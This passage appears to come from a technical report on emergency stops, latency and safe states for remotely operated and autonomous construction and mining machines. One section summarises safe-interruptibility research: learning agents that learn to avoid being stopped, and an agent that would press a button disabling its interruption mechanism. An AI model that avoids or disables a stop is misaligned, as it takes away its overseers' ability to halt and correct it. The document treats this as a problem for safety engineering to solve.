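| Seikitokyu Kogyo, asphalt paver | Remote handset | Engine | 2.9 seconds, average of three |
| Obayashi and partners, dump truck and bulldozer | Wi-Fi | Not specified | About 3 seconds, depending on speed |

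The times are not comparable because the teams measured different things. Kobelco's figure ends when the machines begin to stop, and Taisei's ends when the engine shuts off. IDEC's is the most useful to someone standing nearby because it includes how far the machine moved. A delay that is harmless on a slow machine can be deadly on a fast one. In 2.9 seconds, a paver moving at three metres a minute travels about 15 centimetres, while a truck at 20 kilometres an hour would travel 16 metres if its brakes had not yet engaged.

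On the paver, an ordinary stop from the remote operator's screen took 0.7 seconds, about a quarter as long as an emergency stop. The emergency stop also shut down the engine, which the ordinary stop left running. Someone then had to press the starter on the paver itself to restart it. This guarantees that a person visits the machine, but it could mean a long drive if the site is empty. Taisei's system allowed a remote restart once the cause of the stop was gone.

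Taisei's radio worked over about one kilometre with many buildings in the way and up to nine kilometres over open ground, according to *自動化建設機械の無線緊急停止システムを開発*, a news release by Taisei and the University of Tokyo, which developed the system together. The trial also showed that the button, which stuck out from the transmitter, was easy to press by accident, so the team recommended a protective cover.

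A supervisor in another city needs a different link. The news release lists LTE-M, a mobile-network service for machines, as an option wherever there are base stations. Ichimura, Aoki and colleagues describe a trial of such a stop for off-site operation in *Field Verification in the "Council for Automation and Autonomy in Construction Machinery Operations"*, whose public listing gives no range, response time or failures. The one-kilometre and one-second figures come from the direct radio and shouldn't be applied to LTE-M. On a mobile network, range depends on coverage, and the signal passes through equipment that the contractor doesn't control. If the permission signal travels the same way, a network fault would stop the machine, which is safe for people nearby but could halt work often. Demand for such a link is likely to grow. DECN's *Taisei Corporation Achieves Multiple Successes in Ultra-Remote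 Operation of Construction Machinery* (2025) reported that Taisei operated machines from dozens to hundreds of kilometres away between May and September 2025, using several mobile lines and a satellite link at once.

The trials showed that a stop can work, but gave less evidence of how often it fails. Obayashi's team ran 489 tests of its safety functions without an accident or malfunction. Even if all 489 had been emergency stops, the failure rate could still be up to about 0.6% per stop, at 95% confidence. The distance at which the team's machines stopped from an obstacle varied, and the team advised treating the set distance only as a guide. Komatsu tested a remotely operated excavator and found differences in braking distance and in the angle at which the upper body stopped turning, which it attributed mainly to delays in control signals and video. Aoki reports that by December 2023 nobody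 had yet needed the Naruse truck's emergency stop, so its use there provides no evidence from a real emergency.

In one trial, a self-driving mower received its route over a mobile or site network and then ran without any check that the connection still worked. It had an emergency-stop button on its side and could also stop for people or a loss of satellite positioning, but if the network failed, the remote stop would fail too and the mower would keep going. Aktio and ORAM showed a cruder way to stop a machine that no longer responds to commands. They fitted an excavator with a detector for the electronic tags that workers carry, and throwing a tag towards the machine from outside its working area locked the hydraulics.

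A supervisor who sees two trucks about to collide may not have time to work out which button stops which truck. Taisei therefore designed its system so that one press could stop a whole group of machines. Ichimura, Aoki and colleagues tested this on site, as reported in *On-site verification of a wireless emergency stop system for multiple automated construction machines*. A group stop is quick, but it also halts machines that were in no danger, and some of them may be doing work that is risky to interrupt.

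### When standing still is dangerous

Stopping a machine removes the danger from its motion, but gravity, water and setting concrete continue to act. To find the safe state for a task, an engineer can ask what will still change once the machine is motionless, and what would control that change without power. A task often needs two safe states, one to reach within seconds and another in which people can leave the work.

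If the top of a crane's cable halts abruptly while carrying a load, the load keeps swinging. For small swings, it travels about v√(L/g) to each side, where v is the speed before the stop, L is the length of the cable and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At one metre per second on a ten-metre cable, that is about a metre. The crane should therefore slow down smoothly, as in a category 1 stop, and then hold the load with a brake that springs apply when power fails. It should not lower the load straight away, because somebody may have pressed the button after seeing a person underneath. The load should be left on the ground, but only after someone has checked the landing area, and the crane needs a way to lower it if the main power doesn't return.

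When someone orders a stop partway through a concrete pour, the pump stops, the boom stays where it is and the operator relieves the pressure in the pipe, because concrete under pressure can burst from a pipe joint when somebody opens it. The harder problem is that concrete begins to stiffen within hours, and fresh concrete placed on a hardened surface may not bond with it, leaving a weak plane known as a cold joint. The pour is in a safe state only if it has reached a level where the structural designer has allowed for a joint, or if a second pump can continue before the concrete sets. Engineers should mark those levels in advance, since a remote supervisor can't work them out while the concrete stiffens. If neither option is available, the contractor may have to remove concrete later, which is still better than restarting a pump that could injure someone.

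An unsupported excavation can become more dangerous after every machine has stopped. Soil dries and cracks, rain gets in, and an excavator parked at the edge loads the ground beside the hole. If the pumps stopped in a trench 20 metres long and 1.5 metres wide that takes in ten litres of water a second, the water would rise 1.2 metres in an hour. An emergency stop for the excavator should therefore leave the drainage pumps running on a separate supply. The immediate safe state is a motionless excavator with nobody in the trench or near its edge. Before leaving the trench unattended, the crew has to move the excavator back and either support the walls or refill the hole. Moving the excavator requires a limited restart that allows it to back away slowly but not to dig.

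A machine parked on a slope stays in place only if its brakes and the ground both hold. Even with its tracks locked, it slides if the tangent of the slope angle is greater than the coefficient of friction between tracks and soil. On wet clay with a coefficient of 0.3, the limit is about 17 degrees, so an excavator on a 20-degree slope could slide with its brakes fully on. The first defence is a rule that keeps the robot off such ground. Where the ground will hold, the safe state is to have the spring-applied brakes set and the bucket resting on the soil, so that a slow oil leak can't let the arm sink. An excavator that stops with its bucket in the air needs a controlled way to lower it once somebody has checked that the area below is clear.

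### The ore train that stopped for an hour

The most detailed evidence that a stop must last comes from a railway train with a driver, not from a construction site. On 5 November 2018, a BHP ore train 2.86 kilometres long braked to a halt on a 1.5% downhill gradient in Western Australia. An hour later, most of its brakes released and it rolled away with nobody on board. *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reconstructs the sequence.

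The train had two braking systems. In the older one, a pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and the wagons brake when its pressure falls. A broken pipe therefore stops the train. In the newer one, a cable carries power and brake commands to an electronic device on each wagon, while the pipe stays full. BHP had kept the older system as a backup in case the electronics failed.

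At 3:38 am, a cable connector near the front came apart. The electronic system detected the loss and applied the emergency brakes, and the train stopped about two minutes later, as designed. Most of the wagons were now cut off from the locomotive, and their devices held the brakes on with battery power. After 60 minutes without a signal or outside power, the devices shut down to save their batteries, also as designed, which returned control of the brakes to the air system. Its pipe was still full of air, so it released the brakes.

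The driver was outside in the dark, setting handbrakes one wagon at a time. On that gradient all 268 wagons needed them, which would have taken much longer than an hour. A crew had come to help but started on the wrong train. The loaded train weighed about 42,500 tonnes, so gravity pulled it downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 640 tonnes. The train ran for 91 kilometres and reached 162 kilometres an hour before controllers deliberately derailed it. The crash destroyed two locomotives, 245 wagons and two kilometres of track, but nobody was hurt.

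Moving the brake handle to a position that empties the air pipe would have held the train. The procedure required this step, but the driver left it out. BHP had added it in April 2017, after learning about the 60-minute release from an earlier incident, but had not clearly explained to drivers why it mattered. BHP later reviewed 14 such events, including this one, and found that drivers had missed the step in nine. Given how often they missed it, the weakness lay mainly in a design and procedure that depended on drivers remembering a poorly explained step.

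The train's automatic protection system detected the movement and sent a brake request, then did so again when the train passed a red signal and exceeded its speed limit. These requests had no effect because they went to the same electronic brake controller, which was already commanding maximum braking and could not reach the wagons beyond the break. The protection system had no valve of its own to empty the air pipe.

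Taisei's permission signal makes a truck stop when the radio fails, but something else has to keep the truck still after its batteries die. To test this, a contractor can stop an unloaded robot on the steepest slope it may work on, with the area below clear, disconnect the radio and all power, and check the next day whether it has moved. The test should last at least as long as it could take someone to reach the site. The robot should not need a distant person to send a second command within the hour to stay still.

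### Keeping the stop separate from the software that drives

The failed brake requests also show why a backup stop should not pass through the equipment it backs up. In *建設機械施工における安全確保に関する一考察*, Moteki, Yamaguchi and Yuta (2023) apply the same reasoning to construction machines. They advise assuming that an automated machine cannot cope with situations outside its plan, so they consider it essential that someone outside an unmanned machine monitors it and can stop it in an emergency. They also list a stop independent of the control system among the defences against a runaway.

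The case for stopping the machine with hardware separate from its controller is stronger when the controller is learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules an engineer wrote. If a learned controller misreads a scene or freezes, it may also mishandle the order to stop. Robot controllers built on language models may also fail to accept such an order. Testing can't easily rule these failures out. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous operation by one machine. A software update could make those hours irrelevant. Engineers can more easily check a relay and a valve, which are simple enough to analyse part by part.

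The safety controller usually sits between the driving software and the machine's power. The software can move the arm only while the safety controller holds open a supply valve, which the software cannot open itself. In IDEC's trial, the emergency stop also used a different wireless method from the excavator's controls, and the excavator could not restart until someone had reset both the transmitter and the stop button on the machine.

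Complete separation is harder in a category 1 stop, because something has to steer and brake the truck while it slows down. If the learned controller does this, the stop depends on the software that may have caused the emergency. For one of its products, Schneider Electric describes the controlled part of such a stop as "not safety-relevant", so the protection comes from removing the power afterwards. A robot could similarly have a short conventional program take over the braking and a separate timer cut the power after a few seconds, whether or not the truck had stopped. A failed controller couldn't delay the power cut, though the cut might still cause a skid.

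People can defeat an independent stop too, especially one that trips needlessly. Otake and Saito, of the contractor Kajima Road, describe this problem on crewed excavators in *油圧ショベル用エリア限定型自動停止システム*. Devices meant to keep the boom away from overhead wires trip at a set angle even where there are no wires, so operators switch them off and then forget to turn them back on where there are wires. Kajima Road limited the automatic stop to areas with overhead hazards. A robot that halts at every brief loss of radio signal similarly tempts people to bypass the stop receiver. Better radio coverage would reduce that temptation without weakening the protection.

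### Can a robot learn to avoid being stopped?

A separate stop path can halt a machine whatever its software does, but a controller that is still learning could change its behaviour so that people have fewer chances to use the stop. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

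"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent going out, an outdoor job therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The interruptions were meant to protect the robot, but they became part of the task it was learning. An excavator that people often stop beside a footpath might similarly learn to leave that part of the trench undug.

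Orseau and Armstrong's remedy begins by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's behaviour. The probability that the robot takes action a is then

θI × π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)

Here π is the robot's own policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π_INT is the policy imposed during an interruption, such as standing still. I indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), and θ is the probability that an interruption then takes effect. A robot is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy comes to perform as well as the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. It then has no learned reason to avoid or seek the stop button.

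Some learning methods, including Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa, another standard method, both estimate the value of each action from the reward it brings plus the value of what follows. Q-learning bases the second part on the best available next action, so a forced halt doesn't lower its estimate. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next. If that is a forced halt, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the step that led to it and learns to avoid such steps. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

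The proofs require a condition that makes them unsuitable as a design for an emergency stop. While the robot is learning, θ must stay below 1 to allow it to keep exploring, so it sometimes ignores an order to stop. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof for Q-learning, θ is 1 − 1/log t after t steps, and the robot still ignores about 7% of orders after a million steps. A faster schedule reduces this to 1% after 10,000 visits to the same situation. A robot that has finished learning can obey every time, but while a robot is still learning on site, the physical stop has to work every time, even if this impairs its learning.

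The results also do not cover every method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which proposes simple test environments for learning software, classes policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps. Engineers often train robots with these methods. One of the environments contains a button that disables the interruption mechanism, and software that pursues reward alone would press it. On a building site, the equivalent might be driving behind a hill that blocks the radio. Taisei's permission signal removes the benefit of blocking the radio, because the machine stops when it loses the signal. Interrupting one robot in a group can also change what the others learn, a problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses.

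Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has specified the right reward, and they leave planned interruptions unsolved. They give the example of a robot that people switch off at two o'clock every night. The robot should both accept the interruption and prepare for it, which they suggest may need a completely different solution. A crane, for instance, would have to set down its load before the power goes off. Indifference to interruption alone gives it no incentive to do this, so for now its engineers have to program the preparation.

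## How long does a remote intervention take to have effect?

Intervention latency is the time from when a hazard appears on site to when a person's action brings the machine to a safe state. In the Japanese trials, engineers timed emergency stops from the button press, which leaves out the time a person in front of the machine has already been in danger. On Earth, with a reliable connection, human response and braking take up most of the latency. The network matters more when the connection drops, messages queue, or the machine is not on Earth.

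### Adding up the delays

An intervention goes through nine stages, one after another, so the total latency L is a sum:

L = sensing + encoding + transmission + receiving buffer + human response + return transmission + command queue + controller response + braking

Sensing is the wait for a camera to capture the hazard. This takes up to 33 milliseconds (ms) with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, and up to 17 ms with one that takes 60. These figures assume that the hazard is in view. If a worker is crouching behind the machine, outside every camera's view, sensing lasts until the worker stands up or a camera turns.

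Encoding compresses the video to fit through the radio link. Most methods send a full picture occasionally and only the changes in between. Some save more data by predicting a picture from later ones as well as earlier ones, but the encoder then has to wait for the later ones. *Ultra Low Delay and Resilient Multi-channel Video Encoder for Efficient Remote Construction* describes an encoder for four cameras on an excavator. It predicts only from earlier pictures and refreshes the picture strip by strip, which avoids the burst of data that a full picture causes. In an indoor test, refreshing in strips cut the encoder-to-monitor delay from 114 ms to 66 ms.

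After transmission, the video enters a buffer, a temporary store that smooths delivery but adds delay. The operator then has to notice the hazard, decide what to do and press the control. The command travels back to the site, where it may wait behind earlier commands before the machine's controller acts on it.

The controller can take longer to respond than its designers intended. Queensland's mining regulator, RSHQ, issued the alert *Uncontrolled movement of remote-controlled mining equipment* (2023) after several incidents in underground coal mines in which machines kept running for a short time after an order to stop.

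Braking comes last. For a moving machine, the distance it covers usually matters more than the time:

d = vT + v²/2a

Here d is the distance the machine travels from when the hazard appears until it stops, and v is its speed at the start. T is the sum of the first eight delays, and a is the braking rate, the speed the machine loses each second. The first term is the distance travelled at speed v before the brakes act, and the second is the distance travelled while braking.

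### A haul truck and a printing robot

Suppose a supervisor remotely stops a haul truck moving at 20 km/h (5.56 m/s). The video takes 68 ms to reach the supervisor and the command takes 10 ms to return, the delays that *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues, 2026) measured between two institutions 760 kilometres apart. The other values are assumptions: a 200 ms buffer, 1.5 seconds for the supervisor to respond, an empty command queue, 100 ms for the controller and braking at 2 m/s².

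T is then 1.878 seconds. The truck travels 10.4 metres before it starts to brake and another 7.7 metres while braking, so it stops after about 18.1 metres and 4.7 seconds.

Lowering this truck's speed limit would shorten its stopping distance far more than a faster network would. Removing all 78 ms of network delay would cut the distance by less than half a metre, and removing the buffer would cut it by 1.1 metres. If the supervisor was looking at another screen and took five seconds to respond, the truck would travel another 19 metres, more than doubling the total. Halving the truck's speed would cut the total to 7.1 metres, because braking distance increases with the square of the speed.

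The braking rate depends on the ground, which a distant supervisor may misjudge. In March 2019, after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, two autonomous trucks lost traction and collided, one moving at about 14 km/h and the other at 27 km/h, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. Fully Loaded reported that BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather changed suddenly. At 27 km/h, a truck needs 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s², but 56 metres if a slippery road allows only 0.5 m/s². On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity takes about 1 m/s² off the braking rate, which would double the 14 metres to 28.

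Signal travel accounts for nearly all of the time it takes to stop a slow robot on a distant planet, and braking hardly matters. Round-trip delay is the time for a signal to travel from the site to the supervisor and for the reply to return. Suppose a robot on Mars prints a wall at 0.1 metres per second with a 40-minute round trip. If the material turns out to be defective, the robot lays another 240 metres of it before a correction arrives, even if someone on Earth responds instantly. In a ring-shaped wall 20 metres around, that would put twelve more layers on top of the fault. Ten minutes of discussion on Earth would add another three. A command from Earth could limit how much of the wall has to come down, but the layers printed before it arrived would still be lost.

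### Delays from site Wi-Fi to Mars

Nakajima and colleagues put four cameras and their encoder on a Hitachi excavator and operated it remotely over five kinds of link, measuring each for three minutes. They did not test a geostationary satellite link, where a signal travelling at the speed of light needs at least 240 ms to go up about 36,000 kilometres and back down. For the Moon, Dinc and colleagues give a round trip of about 3 to 10 seconds, with the longer figure based on the communication system for NASA's VIPER rover. Light takes only about 2.6 seconds to make the round trip, so ground stations and relays can account for most of the delay.

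| Link | Typical delay, one way | Longest delay measured | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh Wi-Fi, excavator moving | 12 ms | 142 ms | Field test |
| Direct 5.7 GHz radio, excavator moving | 24 ms | 402 ms | Field test |
| Public LTE mobile network, excavator moving | 46 ms | 175 ms | Field test |
| Private 5G, excavator still | 44 ms | 56 ms | Field test |
| Starlink low-orbit satellites and optical fibre, excavator still | 60 ms | 290 ms | Field test |
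| Starlink and LTE, excavator still | 84 ms | 203 ms | Field test |
| Geostationary satellite | At least 240 ms | None | Distance and speed of light |
| Moon | 1.5 to 5 seconds | None | Half the published round trip |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | None | Distance and speed of light |

The field-test figures cover only network delay. According to a Japanese account of the same tests, the camera, encoder, decoder and monitor added 103 ms, including about 17 ms for the camera. With average network delay, the total from camera to monitor therefore ranged from 115 ms over mesh Wi-Fi to 163 ms over Starlink and fibre. At the slowest moment on the Starlink link, a picture would have been nearly 400 ms old when it appeared.

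Some links had much longer delays when the excavator moved. On the direct radio, the longest delay rose from 8 ms with the excavator parked to 402 ms with it driving and turning, because the machine could come between its own antenna and the base station. Delays are also more dangerous then, since a swinging excavator can hit anyone standing beside it. The mesh network was less affected because it could send data through another base station.

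Delayed video may also mean that commands will be delayed. When Dinc and colleagues drove a small rover over their link, video and command delays often rose together, which suggests that the same network problem caused both. A supervisor who presses stop when the video freezes may therefore be sending the command while the link is at its worst.

Distance within one country adds little delay. In June 2025, operators in Hokkaido controlled two construction machines at a test site in Tsukuba, near Tokyo, by low-orbit satellite. MLIT lists the trial among the uses of its research platform. *Local 5G deployment using SpaceX's Starlink low-earth orbit satellites Case Study 2* (Son, 2025) reports that the operators dug and hauled earth from 900 kilometres away with an end-to-end latency of 180 ms. Each machine carried four cameras, and two more on the ground gave an overview. A private 5G network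 gathered the signals on site, and a Starlink Mini antenna passed them on.

The 180 ms delay is only 17 ms more than the 163 ms over Starlink and fibre in the earlier tests. Light crosses 900 kilometres of optical fibre in about 4.5 ms, so most of the 180 ms came from equipment and routing. The organisers announced a single figure, but a supervisor also needs to know how long the worst delays lasted and how often they occurred.

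### How a smooth picture can be an old one

Video leaves a machine at regular intervals but arrives irregularly, because some data packets take longer than others. Engineers call this variation jitter. A monitor that shows 60 pictures a second needs a new one every 17 ms, and if a packet arrives too late, the decoder has to skip its picture. A jitter buffer prevents this by holding early packets until the late ones have had time to arrive.

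Nakajima and colleagues advise making the buffer large enough to absorb the greatest jitter expected. On their Starlink and fibre link, packets took between 33 and 290 ms to arrive, with an average of 60 ms. To lose none of them, the buffer has to hold each packet until 290 ms after it was sent. This gives the supervisor steady video but adds an average of 230 ms of delay, during which the haul truck would travel 1.3 metres.

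Resending lost packets also adds delay. In the excavator tests it added about 100 ms, for a total of 213 to 261 ms. Without resending, part of a building in the picture broke up when packets were lost. The total delay was still under the 300 ms that the team treats as a working limit for efficient remote driving, so the better picture was worth the extra delay for driving. But delay can be harder for a supervisor to notice than picture damage, because a delayed picture can look perfect.

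The worst case is a video player that never catches up after an interruption. Suppose the link fails for five seconds and the equipment on the machine saves the video until the link returns. If the player then shows every saved frame at normal speed, the video will stay five seconds behind for the rest of the shift. It will look smooth, but the haul truck will be 28 metres further along the road than it appears. A supervisor watching an empty road may not notice the delay, because old and new pictures of an empty road look the same.

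The remedy is for the camera to timestamp every picture. The supervisor's computer subtracts that time from the current time and displays the picture's age. If the age exceeds a set limit, such as half a second, the computer discards the backlog and jumps to the newest picture. If no recent picture is available, the screen should turn grey and the supervisor should treat the view as lost. The displayed age is accurate only if the two clocks agree. If the machine's clock is 300 ms ahead, every picture will appear 300 ms newer than it is.

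### Old commands that run after a stop

Commands can pile up in the supervisor's computer, in a modem or in the machine itself. If a teleoperation system sends a truck 20 driving commands a second and the link fails for three seconds, 60 old commands may be waiting when it returns. If the truck works through them at the normal rate, a stop command at the end of the queue takes effect three seconds late, and a truck moving at 20 km/h travels another 17 metres in that time. Internet connections that guarantee delivery in the original order can cause this even if the machine has no queue of its own, because they hold back later messages until a missing one has arrived.

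Giving a stop command priority lets it overtake all other commands, but the machine must also empty its queue when it receives the stop. Otherwise, the next old command may set it moving again. It also has to reject driving commands that are still in transit, which it can do if every command carries a serial number. After stop number 500, the machine rejects all commands numbered below 500 and accepts higher ones only after someone with restart authority has reset it.

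Each driving command carries an expiry time, so the machine discards old commands even when nobody has ordered a stop. On the Starlink and fibre link, where the longest delay was 290 ms, an expiry time of 400 ms would let normal commands through, allow for a small difference between the clocks, and delete nearly everything left over from a three-second failure. Expiry times give less protection as the normal delay grows. Over a link to the Moon that took five seconds each way, the expiry time would have to exceed five seconds, and a truck at 20 km/h covers 28 metres in that time.

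A stop command should stay valid longer than a driving command. A late driving command is dangerous because the scene may have changed, while a late stop usually only delays the work. An exception is work that is risky to interrupt, such as a concrete pour. A stop command could specify the task it applies to, so that one meant for the morning's digging doesn't halt the afternoon's pour.

Engineers can also send commands and video over separate channels. Nakajima and colleagues recount that at the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant, operators received video over Wi-Fi and sent commands by a separate low-power radio. In their own tests, they sent both over one network. The commands needed less than one kilobit per second, and the four cameras needed about 12,000. A single network is simpler to set up, but a surge of video can delay the commands, so the encoder has to stay strictly within its share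 of the bandwidth. In the Japanese trials, the wireless emergency stops that had their own radio channel avoided this delay.

### Networks that store messages for hours

Most internet traffic relies on a continuous path between sender and receiver. There may be no such path between Earth and Mars, because a planet is in the way or the relay spacecraft is on the other side of its orbit. Store-and-forward networks handle this by passing each message to the next station, which keeps the message until the next link is available. RFC 9171, an internet standard from 2022, defines one such method, the Bundle Protocol, in which each message travels as a self-contained "bundle".

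The signal's travel time is only part of the delay. Suppose that a relay passes over the printing robot every six hours. A stop command that just misses one pass waits almost six hours for the next, and at 0.1 metres per second the robot lays more than two kilometres of material in that time. The store-and-forward network has worked correctly, but the command arrives too late to prevent that work.

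Under RFC 9171, every bundle carries its creation time and a lifetime, and the stations along the way should delete it once that lifetime has passed. If a sender gives an order to drive to the next trench a lifetime of one hour, a relay in orbit is meant to delete the order after an hour rather than hold it until the next day. The stations no longer apply this limit once the robot has received the bundle, so if the robot queues the order, it needs to check the expiry time again before it moves.

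The 2007 version of the Bundle Protocol let senders mark a bundle as urgent. The later version, RFC 9171, dropped that marking, so a project that wants stop commands to go first has to add its own rule at every relay. Even then, priority only moves a stop command ahead of other waiting messages and can't make the next pass come sooner.

### How long should a machine wait for a heartbeat?

A machine that relies on a heartbeat signal stops by itself when the link fails, but someone has to choose the timeout, which is how long the signal can be absent before the machine stops. Shortening the timeout reduces how far the machine can travel while nobody can intervene, but makes it stop for more harmless interruptions.

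Suppose a machine is sent ten heartbeats a second and each has a 0.8% chance of being lost, the packet loss that Nakajima and colleagues measured on the direct radio with the excavator moving. If the machine stopped at the first missing heartbeat, it would stop about 290 times an hour. If it waited for three missing in a row, it would stop about once in 55 hours, and at 20 km/h it would travel only 1.7 metres in those 300 ms. The 55-hour figure assumes that losses are independent, but in practice they come in runs, for example when the machine turns its antenna away. In a three-minute test, the same radio had a delay of 402 ms, which could trip a 300 ms timeout.

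A better calculation starts from how long interruptions last. If a link has λ interruptions an hour with an average length of m seconds, and long ones are exponentially rarer than short ones, the number of false stops an hour is

N = λe^(−τ/m)

where τ is the timeout. The distance the machine travels after the last heartbeat is

D = v(τ + c) + v²/2a

where c is the controller's response time. The table applies both formulas to the haul truck, with ten interruptions an hour that last half a second on average. The interruption figures are assumptions, and a contractor would have to replace them with measurements from the site.

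| Timeout | Distance from last heartbeat to standstill | False stops in a ten-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 9.9 metres | 55 |
| 0.5 seconds | 11.0 metres | 37 |
| 1 second | 13.8 metres | 14 |
| 2 seconds | 19.4 metres | 1.8 |
| 5 seconds | 36.0 metres | Fewer than 0.01 |

Each extra second of timeout adds 5.6 metres to the distance travelled and cuts false stops to about a seventh. Since a needless stop does far less harm than an accident, the contractor should set the distance from the clear space around the machine, then choose the longest timeout that fits. With 20 metres of clear space, the truck may wait 2.1 seconds. If it still stops too often, the contractor can improve the link or slow the truck down. At 10 km/h, the same space allows 6.4 seconds, which makes false stops very rare.

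The machine itself has to run the timer that stops it when its link fails. *Robotics Under Construction* (Uchiito, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes an autonomous Komatsu crawler carrier with a top speed of 10 km/h. Its fleet-management software monitors heartbeat signals from every connected device on the site and triggers a remote stop if any of them ceases. The carrier can therefore be stopped when a tracker fails and the software loses the position of a worker or another vehicle. But the remote stop may never reach a carrier whose own link has failed.

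A heartbeat shows only that the equipment sending it works and that the link is open. A computer can keep sending heartbeats when the supervisor has left the room, or when the video has failed and only the much smaller command signal still gets through. A simple solution to the video problem is for the supervisor's computer to send heartbeats only while it is receiving recent pictures, so that the machine stops if the supervisor loses the video.

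When a machine has stopped because it lost its signal, someone has to decide whether it may resume once the signal returns. On the crawler carrier, a brief connection problem causes what Uchiito and colleagues call a recoverable stop, while a hardware or positioning fault requires a system restart. Lost communication has put people in the most danger when machines resumed automatically, although automatic resumption is tempting on a site with many short interruptions.

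### Trucks that drove off as people boarded

Two autonomous haul trucks at a mine in Western Australia drove forward as operators were trying to climb aboard, according to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator.

A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the trucks failed. The two trucks stopped, and staff believed the trucks had lost communication and could not restart by themselves. Operators went out to recover them manually. Staff also gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles in the area.

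In fact, both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost communication and the system had put a "safety bubble" around each one, which held the trucks back. When someone deactivated the last disconnected vehicle, its bubble disappeared, and the trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove off. One operator got into a cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck went past.

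The stop had worked, but the trucks were in "exception mode", a temporary hold, rather than the suspended mode that would have made them safe to approach. People on the ground could tell the two modes apart only by the colour or pattern of the mode lights, which the operators did not observe. DMIRS also found that people could override functions designed as critical safety controls, that the network had little redundancy, and that the trucks did not detect a person about to board. Earlier communication faults may have made the operators less wary.

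The last command acted like a queued command with no expiry time. It stayed pending during the stop and ran as soon as the obstacle disappeared, although the scene had changed. If the trucks had discarded the command after a minute at rest, deactivating the last vehicle would not have triggered it.

DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also asked them to assess the risks before letting anyone override a safety control, to provide robust communication networks, and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control so that people don't have to walk to them.

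In August 2023 a similar sequence ended in a collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. Communication failed on a circuit of autonomous trucks, and the operator of a crewed excavator lowered its bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was going back to the cab, communication resumed and a truck already in position for loading started to reverse towards the excavator, according to RSHQ's *Coal Periodical October 2023* (2023). *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reported that the operator could not move the boom out of the way in time. The truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm, but nobody was hurt.

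Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. Replacing a part would therefore not have prevented the incident. The inspectorate told mines to review how they start up after a communication failure. A union representative said that no vehicle should operate while a mine worker is on the ground in the area.

A third case provides weaker evidence. In February 2019, a slow-moving autonomous truck hit a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. The headline of *Not so autonomous* attributed the collision to a Wi-Fi outage, while Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed. Both could be true, because a truck can follow its programming correctly and still hit something if that programming handles a lost connection poorly.

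A contractor could prevent the first two sequences by keeping a machine stopped after any loss of communication until a named person has confirmed that nobody is near it. With the two-second timeout in the table, a truck would need this check about twice a shift. If each check takes two minutes, that adds up to under four minutes a shift for one truck, but more than an hour for a fleet of twenty. A contractor who can't spare the hour might let machines resume automatically after interruptions of a few seconds, provided that nobody has entered the area. Once anyone has set out towards a stopped machine, it should stay stopped until that person reports being clear.

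## What can a person still control as the delay grows?

Delay affects steering more than stopping. A stop command that arrives late still stops the machine, but steering depends on the operator responding with each joystick movement to something they have just seen. With a delay of a second or two, most people can no longer steer continuously. They can still choose tasks and check plans when a reply takes most of an hour, provided the machine can do more on its own.

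### Move, wait and move again

People can still steer when the delay exceeds 300 ms, the working limit in the excavator tests, but as it grows they begin to pause between movements. In a path-following test for remote surgery, reported in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people began pausing at delays of 1.5 to 2 seconds. Pausing kept them accurate but made them slower. When the experimenters set the pace to prevent pauses, accuracy fell sharply at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

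Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had studied the same behaviour in the 1960s. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long people took to grasp a small block with a remote gripper that moved in two directions, at delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Longer delays slowed the task by an amount that could be predicted from how people worked without delay.

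Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators, without being told to, made a movement and waited for the picture to catch up before making the next one. Engineers call this the move-and-wait strategy.

An operator who makes a short movement and then waits can see where the gripper really is, and so avoids chasing an outdated position. Suppose a gripper moves at 5 centimetres per second, the round-trip delay is three seconds, and the operator lets go of the joystick on seeing the gripper reach the block. The gripper overshoots by 15 centimetres, half before the picture arrives and half while the stop command travels to the gripper. Steering back in the same way produces the same error in the other direction.

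The price of this accuracy is time. In simplified form, a task takes

T = T₀ + N(d + r)

where T₀ is the time it takes without delay, N is the number of waits, d is the round-trip delay and r is the operator's reaction time after each wait. If a task takes 60 seconds without delay and needs 20 waits, a three-second delay and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds add 64 seconds, which more than doubles the total.

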